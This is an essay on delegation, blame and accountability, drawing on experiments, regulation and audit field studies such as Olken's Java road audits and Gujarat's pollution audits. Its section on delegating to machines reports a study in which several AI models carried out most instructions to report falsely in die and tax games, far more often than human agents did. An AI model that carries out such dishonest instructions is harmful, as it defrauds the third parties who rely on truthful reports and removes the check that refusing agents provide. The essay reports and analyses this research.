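People can also reduce their part in an act by asking somebody else to do it. In three experiments, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, had some participants repeatedly decide how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

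The principals tended to hire the agents who gave away the least. A principal choosing among agents who usually share 3 dollars, 1 dollar and nothing can hire the one who shares nothing without asking anyone to be selfish. The agent can tell himself that he is doing what the principal wants, and neither has to feel that the decision was entirely his own.

A principal may also delegate because other people will blame the agent. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this with groups of four students in Zurich. The first player could divide 20 points equally, with 5 for each player, or unequally, with 9 each for himself and a second player and 1 each for the other two. In some sessions, he could instead let the second player choose. In some sessions, one of the last two players could spend a point to take up to 7 points away from the others.

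When the first player chose the unfair division himself, the losers took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he delegated the choice and the second player chose the unfair division, they took only 1.31 points from the first player and 3.96 from the second. First players seem to have expected this, since they delegated 17 per cent of the time when nobody could punish them and 56 per cent when somebody could.

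Delegating was also profitable. Two-fifths of the second players chose the unfair division, so after punishment a first player who delegated could expect

0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points.

He could expect 4.80 if he chose the fair division himself and 4.73 if he chose the unfair one.

Bartling and Fischbacher repeated the game for ten rounds with the same students, and the losers did not learn to punish the first player more. In another version, he could delegate only to a die, so there was nobody else to blame. The die had a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair division. The losers still punished him less when it did, and he lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when he chose that division himself.

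Delegation didn't make unfair outcomes more common in this experiment. With punishment available, 38 per cent of groups ended with the unfair division when the first player had to decide, and 39 per cent when he could delegate. The second players were often fairer than the first player may have wanted, and he couldn't replace them. Hamman and colleagues' principals could choose their agents, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Managers in a company can usually choose whom to hire and promote, so Hamman and colleagues' result seems the better guide there.

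To explain the losers' decisions, Bartling and Fischbacher proposed that people assign responsibility according to how much each player raised the chance of the unfair result. If the chance was p at the start and β after the first player delegated, his share of the responsibility is

(β − p) / (1 − p),

and the second player's share is (1 − β) / (1 − p). This measure predicted punishment better than the alternatives they tested. It would be a poor rule for judging executives, though. In a company where misconduct is already very likely, β is hardly greater than p, so a manager who knowingly hands a decision to a dishonest subordinate would bear almost none of the blame.

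### Rules, goals and machines

People increasingly delegate to software. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects honesty, using a game in which participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting only sixes would earn 60.

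In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote rules that told the machine what to report for each number. Others chose a set of example reports, some honest and some not, for the machine to learn from. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants |
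|---|---|
| By the participant | about 95% |
| By a machine following the participant's rules | about 75% |
| By a machine trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| By a machine given a goal on the dial | about 15% |

A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar figures.

A participant who cheats by writing rules has to write something like "if the die shows a 2, report a 6", which is plainly an instruction to lie, whereas one who uses the dial only has to turn it towards profit and leave the rest to the machine. Köbis and colleagues think this vagueness makes cheating morally easier, because people don't have to admit to themselves what they are asking for. But honesty also fell by 20 percentage points when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation.

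The 15 per cent figure should be interpreted with care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so choosing at random would have produced a figure of about 14 per cent. Participants who chose the middle of the dial may not have clearly intended to cheat. Köbis and colleagues also analysed the numbers reported, which avoids this problem, and their main findings held.

Managers set goals as well as rules. A sales director who tells staff to double their sales, without saying how, is in much the same position as a participant who used the dial. The experiment suggests that the director may accept a result he would have been ashamed to order, though it didn't involve managers and the stakes were only a few cents.

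In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, 390 people wrote instructions for a die game in ordinary language, for both a human agent and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for dishonesty, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. Across this game and a similar one about paying tax, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing lost them money. The machines carried out about 95 per cent in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. Explicitly forbidding false reports at the end of each instruction reduced the machines' cheating more than a general reminder about fairness did. The machines ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced these, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

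An employee who refuses a dishonest order protects people outside the organisation. If such an order had to pass through five people, each of whom would independently obey it 40 per cent of the time, it would get through about 1 per cent of the time. With five machines that each obey 95 per cent of the time, that figure would rise to 77 per cent. Employees can provide this protection only if they can recognise the order as dishonest, which the three employees at the insurer could not do.

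Delegating to machines can also improve conduct. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, studied a game in which a group must jointly contribute enough to avoid a likely loss. People who delegated their contributions to artificial agents behaved more cooperatively, possibly because they had to decide in advance, which Hume thought made people more willing to choose the greater good.

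### A warning lost between five departments

Thompson believes investigators can find responsible individuals more often than people assume. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) uses two tests to identify them. The person's act or omission must have contributed to the outcome (the causal test), and the person must not have acted under compulsion or in excusable ignorance (the volitional test). The opposing view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) sets out, attaches blame to a group instead of to particular members.

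Suppose a company makes car seats for children. The design department chooses a lighter buckle and recommends testing it in the cold. Purchasing sends the drawings to the testing department but leaves out the recommendation. Testing runs the standard test at room temperature, and the buckle passes. The legal department confirms that the law requires no other test. Sales, which wants the seats in shops before Christmas, hears that everything is in order and ships them. In January, buckles snap during two crashes and children are hurt.

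The purchasing clerk's omission was a cause, because the testers would have run the cold test if they had seen the recommendation. Thompson rejects the excuse that anyone else in her job would also have sent only the drawings, because every possible replacement could say the same and nobody would ever be responsible. The testers didn't know about the recommendation, but they were negligent if engineers generally know that this plastic becomes brittle in the cold. The lawyers correctly answered the question they were asked. The sales manager didn't know about the buckle either, but if he pressed the other departments to hurry, he should have expected someone to cut corners. The designers' warning counts in their favour, although they never asked what happened to it.

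Responsibility is easier to assign when the outcome is described narrowly. Nobody in the company can fairly take the blame for "the injuries" as a whole, but an investigator can say who left out the recommendation and who failed to ask for a cold test. Blaming only the company would treat the clerk, the testers and the lawyers alike, even though their conduct differed, and would teach their successors very little. Thompson makes a similar criticism of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission deliberately avoided blaming individuals in its 567-page report, and one of its chairmen later said that naming them would have torn it apart.

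The opposing view is stronger if the company's transfer form had no space for recommendations and the clerk had been told to send only the form. In that case she did her job properly, and so did the testers, if nobody could have expected them to know about the plastic. The children would still be hurt, and the fault would lie mainly in the form. Some of the people who designed it may have left years ago. The company can still pay compensation and change the form, so holding it responsible makes sense even if no employee did anything seriously wrong.

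Thompson accepts that the harm in such cases can exceed all the blame that individuals deserve. I think the example supports him against the claim that *only* the organisation can be responsible, but it also shows that blaming individuals afterwards is often not enough. His solution is to appoint someone in advance to look for defects in how the organisation works. If a warning later goes missing, everyone will know who was supposed to prevent it. This person needs enough independence to criticise colleagues and enough knowledge to spot problems. These requirements can conflict because insiders often learn most from their friends.

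### Naming someone in advance

Congress applied a similar idea to company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify that they have read each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no serious falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the offence is wilful.

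Certification makes it harder for executives to claim that the accounts were someone else's job, but they can still plead ignorance, because they certify only what they know. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rules. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but he said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

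The evidence on conduct is mixed. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Act, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but did more to improve their figures by changing how they ran the business, for example by cutting research or offering discounts just before the end of the year. This is consistent with executives being afraid to sign a false report, since a report that includes sales made at a wasteful discount is still true. But the Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required more checks on internal controls, and the scandals themselves had frightened companies, so the study can't isolate the effect of the signature.

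Investors' reactions are also inconclusive. In the summer of 2002, the US securities regulator ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that share prices hardly responded, but Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their heads certified the accounts. Outsiders find banks' accounts especially hard to judge, so a personal guarantee may matter more for banks.

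Britain went further with its Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. A parliamentary commission had complained in 2013 that leading bankers escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Each senior manager now has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing who is responsible for what. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original law would have required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but an Act passed in May 2016 requires the regulator to prove that they had not.

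Regulators have used the regime to punish at least one manager who relied on someone else's work. When the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system in 2018, many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that the supplier was ready. The losers in Bartling and Fischbacher's game would probably have blamed the supplier. The regulators held Abarca responsible for his own failure to check, although his fine was only about one six-hundredth of the bank's.

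The regime's wider effect on conduct is less certain. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, reviewed it in 2020, the great majority of firms reported that it had improved behaviour. But firms have a reason to say this to their regulator, and managers may be keeping better records of their decisions without making better decisions. The regime covered banks from 2016, insurers from 2018 and most other financial firms from 2019. Comparing misconduct in these groups before and after each date would be a better test than asking firms, although any change at banks could also be a response to the heavy fines of the years before 2016.

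## The working parts of accountability

Regulators could ask TSB's former chief information officer how he had checked the supplier, decide that his answer wasn't good enough, and fine him. A document with his name on it would not have been enough on its own. Bovens's definition of accountability requires an actor, a forum, a duty to explain, a chance to ask questions, a judgment and possible consequences. A scheme that lacks one of these may still do some good, but it usually provides less accountability than its name suggests.

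### What happens when a part is missing

A forum can struggle to identify who is responsible for what an organisation does. Bovens attributes much of what organisations do to "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", since the people who wrote a rule have often left by the time it causes trouble. A forum can then blame the organisation, its head, every member, or each person according to what they did. Bovens thinks the last is the fairest. In the case of fraud at Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, a director who ordered secret accounts would deserve more blame than a finance chief who tolerated them, and a statistician who only processed data would deserve none. Sometimes the law also protects the organisation itself. When Bovens wrote in 2007, most European countries exempted all public bodies from criminal prosecution, so a prosecutor who couldn't identify a guilty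 official had nobody to charge.

School inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain publish their reports online for any parent to read, but no parent is required to respond. Bovens found little evidence that many parents moved their children or complained because of the reports. But head teachers increasingly felt obliged to explain themselves in public, so publication can have some effect even when nobody is required to respond.

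Actors with no duty to explain their conduct can choose when to explain it. A chain of care homes that publishes its accident figures voluntarily might do so only after good years, and families would then think the homes safer than they are. If nobody questions a railway company, it can blame a crash on "a signalling fault" without saying whether its staff had already reported the fault.

Public consultations usually don't let participants pass judgment on officials, who can hear the comments and carry on as planned. The European Commission has presented wider consultation as a way to make itself more accountable. Bovens objects that people who comment on a policy beforehand can't make officials justify it afterwards.

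An ombudsman investigates citizens' complaints against public bodies, often without the power to punish anyone. Many ombudsmen still obtain redress because, like audit offices, they can usually rely on a minister or parliament to apply pressure. For Bovens, accountability requires that consequences be possible, even if none are imposed, and he counts bad publicity as a consequence. Some scholars think explanation and debate are enough by themselves. Ombudsmen's success doesn't settle this disagreement, since officials may cooperate only because they know who will read the report.

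Adding forums doesn't necessarily help, because a court, an auditor and a parliament may each want different information and judge it by different standards. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. For example, a hospital manager who cuts costs to satisfy the auditor may then have to explain longer waiting lists to parliament.

### How large a sanction has to be

Suppose a factory can save 100 by dumping waste in a river. If its owner cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, he will obey the law when

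p × s > g,

where p is the chance that he is caught and punished, s is the sanction and g is what he gains by breaking the rule. Here g is 100. If p is 0.8, the fine must exceed 125. If p is 0.02, it must exceed 5,000. These figures assume that he keeps the 100. If the court takes that away as well, fines of just over 25 and 4,900 are enough.

The chance of being fined can be as low as 0.02 because several things have to happen before anyone pays. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody notices the pollution, a 40 per cent chance that an investigator can then trace it to the factory, and a 10 per cent chance that a court then convicts. Multiplying these gives 0.02. An inspector who takes samples from the factory's pipe makes tracing certain, and the better evidence might raise the chance of conviction to 40 per cent. That raises p to 0.2, so the fine only has to exceed 500. If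 any of the three chances were zero, no fine would deter the factory, however large.

Evidence from crime suggests that large but unlikely penalties don't deter people as well as the formula predicts. According to the formula, a 2 per cent chance of losing 5,000 deters as well as an 80 per cent chance of losing 125, and should deter better if people dislike risk. But the criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much stronger evidence that people respond to the chance of being caught than that they respond to longer sentences, especially when sentences are already long. Offenders may not know the maximum penalty, or may care little about the later years of a long sentence. Legislators may still prefer to raise the fine, since that costs almost nothing and inspectors need salaries.

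A probation scheme in Hawaii called HOPE tested a related idea by jailing probationers almost at once, but usually for only a few days, when they failed a drug test. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported in 2009 that 21 per cent of those randomly assigned to the scheme were arrested again within a year, compared with 47 per cent of those on ordinary probation. However, a later randomised trial of similar programmes in four other American states found no overall reduction in arrests. Even the original result doesn't isolate the effect of certainty, because HOPE also made punishment faster. The evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters people is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular programme of swift punishment.

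### When the actor cannot pay

A factory owner who has only 400 can lose at most 400, even if the fine is 5,000. If he gains 100 by breaking the rule, p, the probability that he is fined, must exceed 0.25 to deter him. The inspector who raised p to 0.2 has not done enough, and a larger fine won't make up the difference.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) analysed this limit for accidents. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat liability for $100,000 the same as liability for $30,000. Such a person takes too little care, and may take up a dangerous activity that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm.

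Suppose this person stores chemicals, and safety checks would take $5,000 worth of his time and cut the chance of a leak from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. A leak does $100,000 of damage, so the checks prevent an average of $8,000 of harm and are worth doing. But they reduce his own expected loss by only 8 per cent of $30,000, which is $2,400, so he skips them.

This calculation assumes strict liability, under which he pays for any leak he causes. Under a negligence rule he pays only if he failed to take proper care, so doing the checks frees him from liability. If he skips them, he has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything he owns. He would do the checks if he had more than $50,000, compared with $62,500 under strict liability. Shavell concluded that negligence rules make the problem less severe, though they don't help an owner with $30,000. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing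 Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, dispute that conclusion for most cases. They also deny that an injurer who can't pay generally poses the same problem as a victim who doesn't sue. A victim's reluctance to sue lowers p in the formula, and a larger award can compensate for that, but only if the injurer has the money to pay it.

An inspector has an easier task than a court because he doesn't have to wait for a leak. If the inspector has a one-in-four chance of discovering that the owner has skipped the checks, a fine of just over $20,000 outweighs the $5,000 saved, and the owner can pay it. The authority could also refuse the owner a licence until he has done the checks. This is the main argument for inspecting before harm occurs when the possible damage is much larger than the assets of whoever might cause it.

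Shavell also described two limits of inspection. The authority has to know which precautions work, and even a company that follows every rule doesn't pay for the risk that remains. In his example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear power station that could cause billions in losses, because it would never have to pay for most of them.

Compulsory insurance would make the utility pay for that risk through its premiums. But if the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may spend less on training once it is insured. Insurance therefore works best when the insurer can carry out some inspections itself. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance altogether, apparently because officials feared that insured people would be careless.

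The state could instead require a minimum level of assets, but that would exclude some businesses that ought to operate. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage, but so rarely that the expected loss is about $100,000. An owner able to pay $100,000 for that risk might not have $2 million. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again found that both remedies can improve decisions about risk but may keep out people with few assets. Prison can deter an owner who has nothing left to lose financially, but it is expensive for the public.

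### How having to explain changes what people think

Having to explain a decision can change how someone reaches it. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on capital punishment, affirmative action, a nuclear freeze and university tuition fees. Some gave their views anonymously. The rest expected to justify their views to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of them were told that this person was liberal, some that the person was conservative, and some nothing about the person's views.

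Everyone also wrote down their private thoughts, either before or after committing to a position. The researchers scored these thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. Someone who simply called capital punishment barbaric scored 1, while someone who thought that certain crimes deserved death but worried about executing the innocent scored 3.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
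|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking was most complex when they had not yet taken a position and didn't know their audience's views. Tetlock and colleagues call this "preemptive self-criticism", because people try to anticipate objections that anyone might raise. When people knew the audience's views, they shifted their own towards them instead. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, those who had time to think first averaged 4.8 with no audience, about 5.5 with a liberal audience and about 4.4 with a conservative one.

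People who had already taken a position responded to accountability by thinking less flexibly. Because they expected to defend the position to someone, they looked for reasons why they were right. Taking a position didn't have this effect by itself, since people with no audience scored about the same before and after taking one.

These are differences in style of thought, and a complicated opinion can still be wrong. Even the highest average, 2.05, is well below the score for seeing two sides of a question. Other experiments did measure errors. Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier studies in which accountability made people less overconfident and less attached to their first impressions. In one of Tetlock's experiments, which Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises, people read the evidence in a murder case. Expecting to justify their verdict helped them only if they knew about it before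 reading, because people told afterwards had already interpreted the evidence.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and identified when accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought. Before they form an opinion, people should learn that they will have to explain it. They shouldn't know what the audience thinks, because otherwise they can just agree with it. The audience members should be well informed and want an accurate answer, so that a glib answer won't satisfy them. They should also have a legitimate reason to ask, or people may resent the question as an intrusion. Finally, the audience should judge how people reached a decision more than how the decision turned out.

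An engineer is in roughly this position if she knows that a competent reviewer will check her calculations but doesn't know which design the reviewer prefers. A minister summoned to explain a failed policy is in a different position, because he made the decision months ago and knows what the opposition thinks of it. But if he expects a hearing on every future policy, he may think more carefully about the next one.

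### How well the conditions hold up

Politicians usually know their audience's views. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that political leaders routinely spend a lot of time with pollsters. City Ethics' *Summer Reading* quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who doubts that people will reason openly when self-interest and strong emotions push them towards a particular conclusion. Gersen and Stephenson's *Over-Accountability* surveys cases in which accountability to citizens leads officials to make worse decisions. For example, an official may adopt a popular policy despite privately thinking it will fail.

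In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had staff from several advertising agencies take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability didn't always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could make them favour whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. Because they were professionals doing familiar work, the result may apply to managers better than results from experiments on students do.

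Careful thought can also go wrong. In another experiment from 1989, Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict students' grades, and those who had to justify their predictions were more easily swayed by irrelevant details. These participants seem to have assumed that a conscientious person would use all the information available. Hall (2015) lists harmful effects that other researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources, flawed employee appraisals and more age stereotyping.

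The advice to judge the process has probably needed the most revision. It makes sense because a good decision can turn out badly through bad luck, and a surgeon judged only on deaths may avoid the sickest patients. But someone judged only on method can follow every approved step without learning from mistakes. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviewed the experiments that favour judging the process and pointed out blind spots in them. In a later ten-month forecasting tournament, researchers randomly assigned people to answer for their methods, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Many officials don't get the clear, frequent results that forecasters do, so judging the process may still be better when results are rare or depend mostly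 on luck.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011) called accountability "more mantra than panacea" in discussing attempts to reform American intelligence agencies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011), they describe the many choices such a reform involves. Analysts might answer to colleagues or superiors, who may be friendly or hostile, tolerant or intolerant of dissent, and mild or severe in response to failure.

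In that last choice, deterrence can conflict with good judgment. A severe sanction discourages deliberate wrongdoing, but it also gives people a reason to hide honest mistakes. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw in which participants played managers whose policy was failing. Participants put the most additional money into the policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. A forum can reduce the temptation to hide mistakes by punishing concealment more heavily than error, but it then needs a way to find out what a manager has concealed.

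## What audits change, and how auditors fail

A forum that wants to know what a manager has concealed usually sends an auditor. Unlike a watchful neighbour, the auditor doesn't need to know the manager or expect to meet him again. Economists have used field experiments and lotteries to test whether auditors improve conduct, and one experiment directly compared auditors with neighbours.

### Auditors and neighbours in Java

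In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A village typically received about $8,800 for building work, more than its government usually spent in a year. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired labourers and explained its spending at three public meetings. Usually only 30 to 50 of a village's roughly 2,500 adults came to a meeting, and most of those who came belonged to the village elite.

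The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4 per cent of these projects. In randomly chosen villages, Olken's staff announced before building began that an audit was certain. In a separate random draw, he chose villages where his staff handed out 300 or 500 written invitations to the meetings, because Javanese villagers think it rude to attend uninvited. In half of these villages, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form, and a staff member read a summary of the replies at the meeting.

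To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much material the roads contained. Olken's team also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. They built four short test roads to learn how much sand and rock is lost during construction when there is no theft.

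| What Olken changed | Spending missing without the change | Spending missing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% |

Audits cut missing spending by nearly a third. The estimate is imprecise, but it rose slightly when Olken included culverts, walls and other small works. The effects of the invitations and forms were too small to distinguish from zero, although attendance at the meetings rose by about 40 per cent.

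The villagers who came protected their own wages. Officials often persuaded people to work on the road unpaid, as a service to the community, and then billed the project for their labour. Invitations cut the missing share of labour costs from 37 to 18 per cent but had no effect on missing spending on materials, which made up most of the cost.

Olson's argument about large groups explains the difference well. Olken estimated that every dollar of stolen materials costs a village $3.41, because a thinner road wears out sooner. If officials steal $500 worth of rock, 2,500 adults lose about $1,700, or 68 cents each. Few people would make an enemy of the village head for 68 cents, but a labourer whom he has cheated of $10 can hope to get it all back. This explanation also seems to fit the evidence better than the possibility that missing wages were easier to notice than missing rock. Villagers'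 suspicions didn't match the wages that were actually missing, and invitations helped less where more of the labourers lived elsewhere and couldn't attend. Olken regards this evidence as suggestive.

Village elites also made the comment forms less effective. The forms reduced missing spending by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points when schoolchildren carried them home, but had no effect when neighbourhood heads distributed them. The heads seem to have favoured the project's supporters when handing out the forms, since those forms came back with more positive comments even though more money was missing.

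Where the forms helped, it may have been because they showed villagers that others had noticed the same problems. Corruption was no more likely to be discussed at meetings with forms than at meetings with invitations alone, but villagers were more likely to do something about it, such as replacing a supplier. Someone who is unsure whether to back a critic of the village head may do so once he knows his neighbours agree.

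Olken's auditors depended on community ties, though his result might suggest that an institution works better than those ties. The auditors rarely found enough evidence for a prosecution, so they read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Officials then had to face their neighbours and, in time, the voters. Olken estimated that guaranteeing an audit would reduce missing spending to about 6 per cent where the village head faced an election within two years. Much of the punishment came from villagers, who learned from the auditors what few of them had reason to investigate themselves.

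Each audit also reduced theft by about $468, more than its cost of about $335. But the experiment covered only one project per village, and auditors who return every year may become easier to bribe. Olken suggests rotating auditors so that they don't form ties with the officials they inspect.

### Voters and prosecutors in Brazil

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors visits for a week or two to examine accounts and inspect public works. The government then posts a summary online, informs the media and sends the report to prosecutors.

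In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2008) used the lottery to study how voters respond to audits. They compared 205 first-term mayors audited before the October 2004 election with 168 audited after it. On average, an earlier audit made little difference to a mayor's chance of re-election. Voters already suspect some corruption, so a report can improve a mayor's reputation as well as damage it.

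Publishing an audit before the election lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points if auditors had found two corrupt violations, and by almost 14 points if they had found three. Local radio strengthened the effect of both damaging and clean reports. A report of two violations lowered the mayor's chance by 11 points in towns with one station, and a clean report raised it by 17 points in towns with local radio.

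These figures leave out eleven municipalities with more than five violations. When Ferraz and Finan included them and assumed that every violation had the same effect, the result was no longer statistically significant. It was significant again when they let the effect vary with the number of violations. The lottery also didn't determine which towns had radio stations, so towns with radio may have differed in other ways. The result held when Ferraz and Finan adjusted for several of these differences.

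Some municipalities were drawn in the lottery more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared them with municipalities being audited for the first time and found 8 per cent less corruption in those audited before. The effect is smaller than in Java, but the two studies measured different things. People in Olken's villages knew that an audit was coming, while both groups in Brazil faced the same chance of a future audit.

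A past audit matters even when the chance of another is the same. Avis and colleagues think this is because mayors don't know how likely future audits are, and take the risk more seriously after going through one. Audits of nearby towns had a similar effect where local media could report them, with each additional audited neighbour reducing corruption by about 7.5 per cent.

An audit could reduce later corruption because voters replace a dishonest mayor, because his successor fears the voters, or because the successor fears prosecution. Brazil's term limits help separate the last two explanations, since a mayor in his second consecutive term can't run again. In simulations by Avis and colleagues, a 10 per cent increase in the chance of an audit reduced corruption by 14.6 per cent among first-term mayors and 9.3 per cent among second-term mayors.

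In their model, legal costs, which include some damage to reputation outside elections, account for 72 per cent of the overall reduction. Past audits also made legal action, such as a police crackdown or conviction, 20 per cent more likely. The 72 per cent figure is less certain than the 8 per cent reduction, because it depends on the model's assumptions about how mayors and voters behave, while the 8 per cent comes from comparing towns chosen by lottery. Still, the evidence suggests that audits affect elections in the short run and that fear of prosecution does more to restrain later mayors.

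Appointed officials may escape both kinds of pressure. Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that senior bureaucrats in Brazil stayed in office after audits, even when auditors had strong evidence of corruption.

### Honest reports from the same auditors

The auditors in Java and Brazil worked for the government, but private auditors often work for the company they inspect, which gives them a reason to please it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing this arrangement would change what auditors report.

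In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring many polluting factories to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. A typical factory paid about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors apparently saved money by skipping some measurements and making up the results.

The trial covered 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the colleges' readings. The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

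One of the pollutants was particulate matter, fine particles that can damage health. The table shows how many readings fell just below the legal limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

| Factories | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Rechecked readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit, but rechecks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, the new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

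The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with how much emissions normally varied. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten.

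### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor's independence depends on who selects and pays the auditor and who rechecks the audits. If a factory can choose its auditor, it will look for a lenient one, so strict auditors will lose customers even if rechecking catches a few false reports.

A factory that controls the auditor's fee can still influence the audit, even if a regulator chooses the auditor. The factory could offer more for a favourable report, or so little that the auditor can't afford to take samples. An auditor whom the factory can't dismiss could also demand a bribe for a good report. A fixed fee from a central fund makes such bargains harder to arrange openly, though it doesn't rule out secret payments.

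Rechecking is necessary because even an auditor with an assigned client and a guaranteed fee can stay at home and invent the readings. Based on the researchers' figures, better pay alone probably would not have prevented this. The new system raised the average fee by 21,000 rupees, but measuring pollution properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than making up the numbers, so an auditor could earn the most by accepting the higher fee and continuing to cheat.

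The second-year bonus reduced the temptation to cheat. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. Cheating could therefore cost an auditor 17,500 rupees in pay but save him 26,000, leaving him 8,500 better off. Fear of losing his certificate may have kept him honest despite this gain, or he may have preferred honest work once it no longer meant losing the contract. These figures are averages, and honest work did pay better for some auditors.

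Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though some non-experimental evidence suggests that the bonus helped. The trial shows that the combination worked. The argument that each part is necessary rests on what an auditor could do if that part were missing.

Gujarat's old system had safeguards too. Auditors needed professional qualifications, could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But a new auditor still had to please the factory to get the job, and hardly anyone checked the reports. The engineering colleges had less reason to cheat, because they never audited these factories and had no business to lose.

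### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, failed these tests as the auditor of Enron, an American energy company. Andersen approved Enron's accounts every year, but Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by more than $500 million since 1997.

Enron selected Andersen as its auditor, and in 2000 paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, senior partners at Andersen discussed whether Enron was too risky to keep as a client. They decided to keep it. According to a summary of the meeting, Enron's fees might reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from its work for the company.

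Andersen risked its reputation for Enron, a client that provided only about half of 1 per cent of the firm's annual revenue of about $9 billion. The partner in charge of Enron's audit depended on the account for much of his standing in the firm, but the loss of reputation would fall on everyone at Andersen. Whether reputation keeps auditors honest therefore depends on the individuals who sign the reports as well as on the firm.

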